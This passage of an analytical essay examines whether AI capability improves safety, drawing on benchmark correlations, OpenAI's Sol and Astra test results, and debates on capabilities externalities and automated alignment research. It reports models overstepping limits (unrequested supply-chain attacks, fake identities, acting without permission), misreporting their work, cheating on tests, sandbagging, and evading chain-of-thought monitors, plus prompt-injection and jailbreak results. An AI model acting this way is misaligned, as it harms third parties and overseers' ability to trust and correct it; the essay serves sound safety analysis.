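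The jailbreak result is reasonable evidence that greater capability had not made models more resistant to jailbreaks by 2024, but weak evidence that it had made them less resistant. The study's three jailbreak tests gave correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, a sample of 26 independent models would give a correlation beyond 0.39 in either direction about one time in 20, and many of the models in the study are closely related.

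### Two ways to score the same forecasts

The choice of formula can decide whether a safety property seems to improve with capability. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is the clearest case. Researchers often score it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence, a simple version of the score is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

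The first part measures calibration, and the second becomes small when a model is nearly always right. Suppose one model answers with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model answers with 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is badly calibrated, yet it gets a far better score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575.

Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated at about 0.96 with accuracy in chat models. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20. A company that reported only Brier scores could honestly believe that its larger models had become better calibrated when they had mainly become more accurate.

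### What the correlations leave out

A rank correlation ignores how much safety improves. The correlation would be 0.9 whether the five invented models had safety scores of 90.0, 90.1, 90.3, 90.2 and 90.4 or scores of 10, 40, 70, 65 and 99. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how steeply safety scores rise with capability.

The correlation also does not identify a cause. The companies that can afford the largest models can also afford more safety training, which might explain why safety rises with capability. Ren and colleagues partly address this by repeating some tests on base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. The correlation was lower but still high, at 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench. Most of the link on these two tests therefore seems to exist before chat training begins.

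A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the closest follow-up, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of the four, R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. On its main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with usable results.

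Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues scored a model as safer the less of each task it completed, so a botched attempt could raise its score just as a refusal did. In their main comparison of 18 models, the highest safety score, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on difficult science questions. Its safety score may partly reflect incompetence, in which case a more capable version of the same model would be more dangerous.

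They also compared the models' knowledge with their behaviour on other tests. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at retail customer service (correlation 0.60) and worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 on 21 models). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was only 0.08. These results don't support the claim that knowledge makes agents behave better, but they don't establish that it makes them behave worse.

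Wang and colleagues also had trouble with small samples. Across seven models, those that were better at resisting harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was only 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Developers usually publish comparisons of only two or three models at a launch, and these deserve even more caution.

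Finally, an attacker needs to succeed only once, however well a model resists attacks on average. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent that reads it. Sol resisted 96.23% of the attempts and Astra 99.79%, an improvement from 1.4 nines of reliability to 2.7. But if each attempt against Astra has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

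People also trust better models with more important work. Suppose an office gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a month. It makes a harmful mistake in 2% of them, and each mistake costs $10, or $200 in total. The next version makes such mistakes in only 0.2% of tasks, so the office gives it 10,000 tasks and access to the payment system, where each mistake costs $500. It again makes 20 mistakes, but they cost $10,000, so the office loses 50 times as much even though the assistant is ten times as reliable. The office may still come out ahead because it gets ten times as much work done.

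### Sol and Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company's own tests mostly support that claim when Astra is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a model met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, during an office task. In another, OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, an easier target outside the assigned task that a well-behaved model should leave alone. A third test gave the models ordinary work in email, sales and other programs, with opportunities to leak data or make unauthorised purchases. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran a separate test of prompt injection.

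AISI reached a less favourable result. It tested Astra before release in a simulated security exercise and counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created false identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. These targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

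| Test (lower is better) | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the honeypot | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful outcome in office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Fell for a hidden instruction within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The older GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's test. Astra, the most capable of the three models, did the most damage in that test, although it behaved better than Sol in the other four.

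Astra's greater skill may explain part of the increase. To complete an attack, a model has to be willing to try it and able to finish it. Sol could not break into the Zero Energy network and Astra could, so Sol may have attempted supply-chain attacks that it was not skilled enough to complete. That wouldn't make Astra any safer, since its attacks do the same harm whether or not an earlier model would have failed. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because AISI states in its summary that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models, and such activity covers more than completed attacks.

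AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, so the 29.2% describes the model, not the product customers can use. But OpenAI ran most of its own alignment tests without its usual safeguards too, so missing safeguards don't explain why Astra did so much worse in AISI's test than in OpenAI's.

Astra often asked for permission before an attack, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A more cautious model would have stopped there. But a human supervisor might have said no, and asking would then have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local targets, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that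 scope.

Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody will get hurt. However, AISI had already seen agents act against real people and organisations during one of its routine evaluations. In October 2026 it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during that evaluation. Mythos 5 is a different company's model, but the incident suggests that developers should not dismiss such behaviour as play-acting.

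### What made Astra behave better?

Astra differs from Sol in more than capability. OpenAI also changed the mix of training text and the way it graded the model's behaviour, and it trained Astra against an automated attacker. According to the news site Forkast, Astra also has a different internal design, called recurrent depth. Any of these changes could explain the better results, and OpenAI attributes several of those results to its safety training.

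Comparing models within one generation removes some of these differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models include Luna, Terra and Sol, which scored 55.7, 57.7 and 60.5 on a benchmark of clinical work. Sol scored highest but was not the safest in office work, where the rates of harmful outcomes were 19.7% for Luna, 13.5% for Terra and 18.8% for Sol. Sol also made the most unauthorised transactions. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

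OpenAI repeated the same test with a written policy on when the models should get the user's approval. Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, though the model itself was unchanged. In this case, a few instructions reduced harmful outcomes more than the difference in ability between Luna and Sol did.

Other evidence favours targeted safety work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety has improved only partly in step with capability, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the AI Security Institute's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several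 hours with a later generation. The department credits better safeguards for this roughly 40-fold increase, though every system the institute tested still had weaknesses.

Where developers have not found a good remedy, newer models have not clearly improved. AISI gave five models hacking exercises with explicit rules and counted how often they tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for three successive OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI ran the other models about as often, these differences could be due to chance. Anthropic's two models tried to cheat in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs. AISI noted that models often described their cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. If so, better understanding might eventually reduce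 cheating, but it did not visibly do so across the three OpenAI models.

### Can the improvements be trusted?

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch plans they would miss in the final answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this has become harder with Astra, which has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to Forkast, Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on OpenAI's test of this control. A higher score means that the chain of thought is a less reliable guide.

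When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (do badly on a test on purpose) without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Because OpenAI had ordered this behaviour, the results show that Astra can do these things, not that it is inclined to. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. The new design may also be partly responsible for the loss of legibility. If so, greater capability has not been proven to cause either that loss or Astra's better behaviour.

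Still, the loss affects how far researchers can rely on the good results. They want to know how Astra behaves when nobody is testing it, but they can observe only how it behaves in tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, examined Astra and found that it often recognised when it was being tested. According to a quotation in the newsletter Transformer, Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

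That conclusion may be too strong for some of OpenAI's tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Sol nearly always reasoned about how it would be graded in the honeypot test. Sol still attacked the honeypot in more than half of the runs, so recognising a test does not by itself make a model behave well, and something else must have changed in Astra. Astra's score of 0% could reflect a real respect for limits or a better idea of what graders want to see. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card, stating that a zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

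OpenAI said little about these doubts in its launch announcement. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket complained that OpenAI had advertised a drop from 48% to 0% in how often its models went beyond an authorised target. The outside tests in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks appeared only in the system card. This differs from safetywashing as Ren and colleagues define it, because OpenAI's tests measured behaviour and not general ability. But it has a similar effect, because readers see the measures that improved and have to search for the ones that did not.

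### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of how it behaved in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in being less "lazy" when a task became difficult.

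Customers want this kind of persistence, but it is dangerous in a model that doesn't stop when it should, because most security measures look like obstacles to somebody trying to finish a job. Jain described the usefulness and the danger as a trade-off that OpenAI had to manage. The case counts against the idea that more capable models become safer by themselves, though it also shows that a developer's tests can reveal such a problem before customers get the model.

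GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra allow a comparison across a smaller upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and 9 percentage points higher on one of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. According to the system card results quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

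Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that safety has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. But some scores had no room to improve, since GPT-6 Astra had already reached 0% on several measures of misbehaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra was, however, more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. The capabilities-oriented argument implies that this fault should have become less common, because a model that understands people better should know that they want to hear about those obstacles.

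## Can safety research avoid advancing capabilities?

Greater capability leaves some faults in place and may worsen others, so researchers have to work on those faults deliberately. But a method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, which creates new dangers. In a January 2023 interview, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called work on capabilities and work on alignment "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other.

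Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, agreed that smarter models make fewer blunders, such as misreading a military crisis. But he was more worried about systems that try to do harm. He argued that making models smarter sooner doesn't reduce that risk, because the weaker models they replace could not kill anyone on purpose. The risk depends on how safe models are by the time they can do serious damage.

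### Measuring both effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that safety researchers evaluate each new method on both a safety metric and a test of general capabilities, such as image classification accuracy or Atari game scores. Any increase in general capabilities from the method is a "capabilities externality". A method improves the safety-capabilities balance if it makes a model safer than the model's capabilities alone would.

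Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They plot various models' accuracy in classifying the photographs against how well they detect anomalies. The detection score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so random guessing would score 50%. In ordinary models, accuracy and detection scores rise together. One method in the plot improves detection only as much as its higher accuracy would predict, while another improves it without a substantial gain in accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside add that if the trend continued, even a model with perfect accuracy would reach a detection score of only about 88%, so better classification alone would not solve anomaly detection.

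An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose each additional point of accuracy normally brings 1.3 points of detection.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Score expected from accuracy | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Method B | 76 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Method C | 82 | 88 | 87.8 | 0.2 |

B and C have equally good detection scores, but nearly all of C's improvement would have come from any method that raised accuracy by six points.

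The result for C depends heavily on the slope of the trend. If detection rises 1 point for each point of accuracy, C gains 2 points beyond the trend, but if it rises 1.5 points, C falls 1 point short. B gains 8 points beyond the trend whatever the slope, because its accuracy has not changed. The measurement is therefore most reliable for methods that do not change general capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to improve the balance, and advise the more cautious ones to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. This advice can conflict. Suppose a method D reaches 82 in accuracy and 98 in detection. It gains 10.2 points beyond the trend, more than B does, but also raises accuracy by six points. A researcher who wants the best balance will choose D, while one who wants no externalities will choose B.

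Hendrycks defended the stricter rule in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. He agreed that the balance is the real goal, but he did not trust researchers to pursue it directly, because they work under competitive pressure, have much to gain from more capable models, and can easily persuade themselves that a capability they want to build will help safety later. A rule against measurable externalities leaves less room for such reasoning.

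Neither rule is meant to set safety researchers against capabilities researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive, because capabilities can also help safety and are needed for people to enjoy the benefits of AI. They want capabilities researchers to focus on those benefits, safety researchers to focus on tail risks, and the two groups to cooperate as security engineers do with other software engineers.

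They also provide a questionnaire, because a benchmark can miss a side effect. It asks researchers to describe one way their work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. It also asks whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task being studied. If so, a model that improves at the task may be improving more generally.

### Learning from human feedback

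The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use routinely. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores more highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique because people can often recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down everything that makes it good.

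Hendrycks and Mazeika object to training models on human preferences because people prefer smarter models. If raters choose the clearer summary and the program that works, the model learns to summarise and program. Companies had already used similar feedback to improve search, advertising and translation, and calling the ratings "human values" does not change what the model learns. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and about the factors that affect whether an act is right.

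Teaching models everyday moral norms may also advance their capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be better at recognising these norms, but we can't tell from that correlation whether teaching a model about morality makes it better at programming. Researchers would have to test separately for that externality, which Hendrycks and Mazeika want to avoid.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models with human feedback, shows that a project's measured effect on capabilities can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI reported in 2022 that raters preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same training initially made models slightly worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A researcher who used only those tests would have found no capabilities externality,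 but one who counted helpfulness as a general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, would have found a large one.

Hendrycks argued that this alignment project made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AGI development. Christiano thought the excitement came mainly from how OpenAI released ChatGPT, letting anyone try it for free. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity. In his view, critics should object to companies that deliberately create hype, not to safety research that makes products more useful.

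Altman's account gives Christiano some support. Altman said in the interview that software developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, and that he had expected somebody else to build a chat product with it. The technique did not start a race during those months. But ChatGPT probably would not have become so popular if its model had been bad at following instructions, so Hendrycks may be right that the research was necessary, even if it was not sufficient.

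### Truthfulness, interpretability and robustness

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 70 right. Accuracy research tries to raise that number. Calibration research tries to make the model express about 70% confidence on average, and honesty research tries to make it report what it holds to be true even if the user would prefer another answer. Only accuracy research gives the model more medical knowledge, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty.

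The division works well for calibration. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error correlates only weakly with capability when measured separately from accuracy. Honesty is harder to separate from commercial success. Christiano pointed out that confident false statements keep companies from using models in many products, so a more honest model is worth more money. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is not the same as general capability. An honest model doesn't necessarily reason better than a dishonest one.

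The distinction is sensible, but it weakens his complaint about InstructGPT, which was partly about the investment that ChatGPT attracted. A safety improvement that makes products easier to sell can attract investment too. Hendrycks and Woodside admit this but think the effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. They also warn that people who refused to do anything that might draw attention to AI could not even discuss its dangers.

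Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Hendrycks called it reliably beneficial because he could not name a leading model whose accuracy it had improved. A possible exception is H3, a language model design from 2022. Its inventors tested designs partly with an exercise based on "induction heads", which interpretability researchers had studied. These are parts of a model that help it continue repeated sequences. This is a plausible way for interpretability to lead to better models, but one example doesn't show that interpretability has noticeably sped up the field.

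This research may also lack side effects because it has had little success. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave transparency, their broader term for making models understandable, the lowest rating for tractability. If researchers eventually learn why a model reasons incorrectly, they can use that knowledge to improve its reasoning. Christiano expected such effects to be especially likely if the work really explained what models do.

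Adversarial robustness research does better at avoiding capability gains. Training an image classifier to resist tampered images often makes it slightly less accurate on ordinary ones, so the result is clearly not a gain in general capabilities. But the lower accuracy gives companies a reason not to use the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire also covers this problem, and they regard a strong trade-off with capabilities or economic value as evidence that a method isn't viable without firm regulation.

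Safety researchers who follow all of this advice therefore need methods that make models neither more capable nor much less capable. Some anomaly detectors meet both conditions, because researchers can add them to a finished model without changing how it classifies images. It is much less clear that a method for making an AI agent reliable at long tasks could meet both, since reliability is a large part of what makes such an agent capable.

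### How much harm does the side effect do?

Christiano argued against avoiding every externality, because researchers who did so would give up realistic safety methods in return for small delays. He estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, that would bring the final result forward by about five weeks. Even an extra 10% of researchers working on capabilities might speed it up by only 3%, because they would often duplicate other people's work and progress depends heavily on computing power.

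These are guesses, as Christiano said. They also describe the average project, while a few projects may cause most of the acceleration. Another participant in the exchange cited Christiano's early work on human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that where people concerned about safety had plausibly sped up the field, they had mostly done so deliberately, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3. If he is right, a rule about accidental side effects would miss the most important cases.

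He also objected to using a ratio. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration, and another that takes the same effort produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 of acceleration. A strict ratio favours the first, although it achieves much less. Christiano preferred a formula of the form

Value = Safety progress − X × Acceleration,

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is less than 9. People who think that every extra month of preparation matters will choose a high X, and those who think that a few weeks hardly matter will choose a low one. The formula doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does show what the disagreement is about.

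Hendrycks had a better reply than citing the ratio. He said that if research on adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should work on something else. A method that makes products much better will attract money anyway, so a safety researcher who works on it adds little.

But companies may stop improving a method once it is good enough to sell, because they have little commercial incentive to fix failures too rare for customers to notice. Safety researchers may still have a lot to contribute there, so commercial interest in a subject needn't keep them away from it. It is a reason to check what companies are already doing before they start.

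Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that safety work can be dangerous because it gives people a false sense of safety and leads companies to release models too early. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, though the field should watch for this problem later. They also note that engineers in other industries guard against false confidence without abandoning safety work.

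### Do the categories make sense?

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has objected that alignment research and capabilities research do not separate cleanly. Alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and it is often unclear how to apply the terms to research. For example, discovering how a model represents its goals may help one person correct those goals and another build a better planner.

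Part of this objection doesn't apply to the proposal in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, because the proposal doesn't require anyone to label whole fields as safety or capabilities. Two methods for improving honesty can affect general capabilities differently. Researchers can measure both effects, which is better than deciding in advance that all work on honesty counts as safety research.

The difficulty arises again when researchers choose their benchmarks, as with InstructGPT. Researchers also can't measure how others will use an idea years later. A method that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged today may still inspire a much more capable design. The measurements are therefore better for comparing existing methods than for deciding which subjects to study, which researchers have to do by judgement.

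### The case for working with the most capable models

Companies that build leading models often justify doing so partly on the grounds that safety research needs such models. Anthropic has argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress was also important.

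Events since then support the claim about dangers. Nobody could have used GPT-2 to study supply-chain attacks like those of GPT-6 Astra. But researchers can study a capable model without building it, as AISI did with Astra. Access to leading models may therefore be enough for much safety research, although changing a model's training usually requires more access than companies give outsiders.

Even Christiano, who considered most side effects acceptable, was doubtful about scaling models up faster in order to study their problems sooner. That acceleration is deliberate and therefore larger, and researchers could often do the same work a little later. He thought they overvalued being first to make an easy discovery. He preferred to focus on research that works well on existing models and to prepare for better ones.

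A company might also argue that it has better motives than its competitors and should therefore reach advanced AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it highly dubious that a company could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if it could, they argue, spending the money on safety research instead might reduce the risk more.

All of this advice assumes that somebody else will build the more capable models. That is realistic for one university group, whose restraint would hardly slow the industry. It is less realistic for a leading company, whose decision affects how soon such models exist. A company responsible for a large share of progress can't claim that it is only using progress that would have happened anyway.

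### When capable models do the safety research

Companies have a newer argument, based on work from 2026, that safety researchers need capable models as assistants as well as objects of study. Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important if safety is to "keep pace".

In April 2026, the company tested its model Claude on a problem that resembles the supervision of machines smarter than people. A weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, and the question is how much of the student's ability the teacher can bring out. Anthropic measured the result as

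Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

In a hypothetical case where the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80, a value of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6, and a value of 0.97 means it scores 79.4. Anthropic reported that two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on four promising methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

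According to The Decoder, the result disappeared in production. The experiment is also a good example of Ngo's point, because the researchers measured progress on supervision by how well the student performed its task, a measure that could also appear in a capabilities paper.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude a wider range of problems. Chen was in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Kirchner works there. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and invented facts, and had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce each one in a small open model. For each fault, they proceeded as follows:

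1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The agents then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

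The score for each test was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such scores using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), so improving on one test didn't raise the overall score if the method made no progress on another. A method that scored 0.75 on two tests and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

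For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

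Chen and colleagues did not fully apply the rule from 2022. They rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that made it better. This protects users from a safer but less useful model. To show that the safety-capabilities balance had improved, they would also have had to check for gains in capability and compare the results with the normal trend. Most methods trained the small model on its own answers, so a large gain in knowledge seems unlikely, but the model could still have become better at using the knowledge it already had.

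In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had optimised for this kind of test, so the scores may overstate how similar the two versions were in other respects. Still, the experiment suggests that a model may not need to be the most capable available to help make its successor safer. If so, a safety team could use existing models as researchers without needing better ones first, although only Anthropic could have supplied the unfinished Opus.

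A more serious problem is that the same system could serve capabilities research. If someone replaced its tests for deception with tests of mathematics, it would search for ways to make models better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Some dangerous faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and others have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet.

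Suppose agents make research with clear scores ten times faster but don't speed up the rest. If 90% of capabilities research has clear scores, it will take 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so it will be about 5.3 times as fast. If only half of safety research has them, it will take 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so it will be about 1.8 times as fast. Both kinds of research speed up in this invented example, but safety falls further behind. Developers could prevent this by giving safety research a larger share of the agents, or by finding better ways to score the remaining safety problems.

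Researchers can't simply hand those remaining problems to the agents. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people judge badly, because errors go unnoticed. Even with clear scores and a monitor, 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the study involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none produced a method they reported. They could exclude them because they had defined the rules and could check the code. On a problem with no agreed test, they would have to rely much more on the agent's own account of its work.

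## Does the focus on severe hazards neglect present harms?

Researchers who argue about capabilities externalities mostly agree that rare, severe dangers deserve safety researchers' time. Other critics want present harms addressed before those dangers, because deployed systems are already hurting people.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the kind of case these critics have in mind. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums, which drove many into debt. A machine learning program helped choose which families to investigate, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over this in January 2021, eight months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their agenda. The harm came from routine use on ordinary applications, so research on long-tail risks would have done little to protect these parents.

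The objection combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Attention to distant risks takes money, talent and public concern away from present harms.
- A narrow community decides what counts as safety and leaves out the people whom AI systems harm.
- Severe scenarios are too uncertain to set priorities, so society should improve its ability to deal with trouble of any kind.

### The boundary of the 2021 agenda

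Hendrycks and colleagues left research on fairness, privacy and ethics to others "for purposes of scope", though they strongly supported it. Their section on alignment still lists fairness among the values that systems should learn to represent, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve, and warns that maximising wealth with advanced machine learning may sharply worsen inequality. The paper therefore treats fairness as a goal for future systems but leaves unfairness in today's systems to other researchers.

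The focus on severe hazards has a good practical defence. One paper cannot cover everything, and researchers on ethics and fairness already had two major conferences of their own, both founded in 2018, while safety researchers had nothing comparable.

The paper's focus on problems that get worse as the technology advances gives weaker support for separating severe hazards from present harms, because discrimination may be one of those problems. In Ren and colleagues' tests, capability was only weakly related to fairness. A biased program also does more harm when many more offices use it.

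*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. Some governments have used "safety" in this broad sense. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. Others want to define safety narrowly. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana complained that people were confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of computer-generated pictures.

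Someone could compare the two kinds of work on their merits and still favour preventing catastrophes, because so much more is at stake. But the 2021 paper doesn't make that comparison. That omission is acceptable in a list of research problems, but less so in a paper that asks the whole field to make safety a top priority. A university that took the paper's definition literally could move a post from fairness research to robustness research and claim to have prioritised safety.

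### Who decides what counts as safety?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised this problem in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* The British government had just put £100 million into a task force on large models and was planning a summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023) considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They also observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

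The cuts are the most concrete sign of crowding out, but they don't show that interest in severe risks caused them. Technology companies laid off staff in many departments in 2022 and 2023 and might have cut these teams anyway. Using the word "safety" for both kinds of work does make such cuts easier to defend, since a company can answer complaints by pointing to its safety research.

*AI safety on whose terms?* calls for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. In the Dutch case, a purely technical response would be to remove nationality from the program's inputs. A sociotechnical response would also involve examining why parents couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and why officials could reclaim a whole year's benefits over a small error.

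Hendrycks and Mazeika take a similar view of safety, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who chooses the problems. A workshop report from the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society says that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, a notable omission because these groups may have knowledge that researchers lack.

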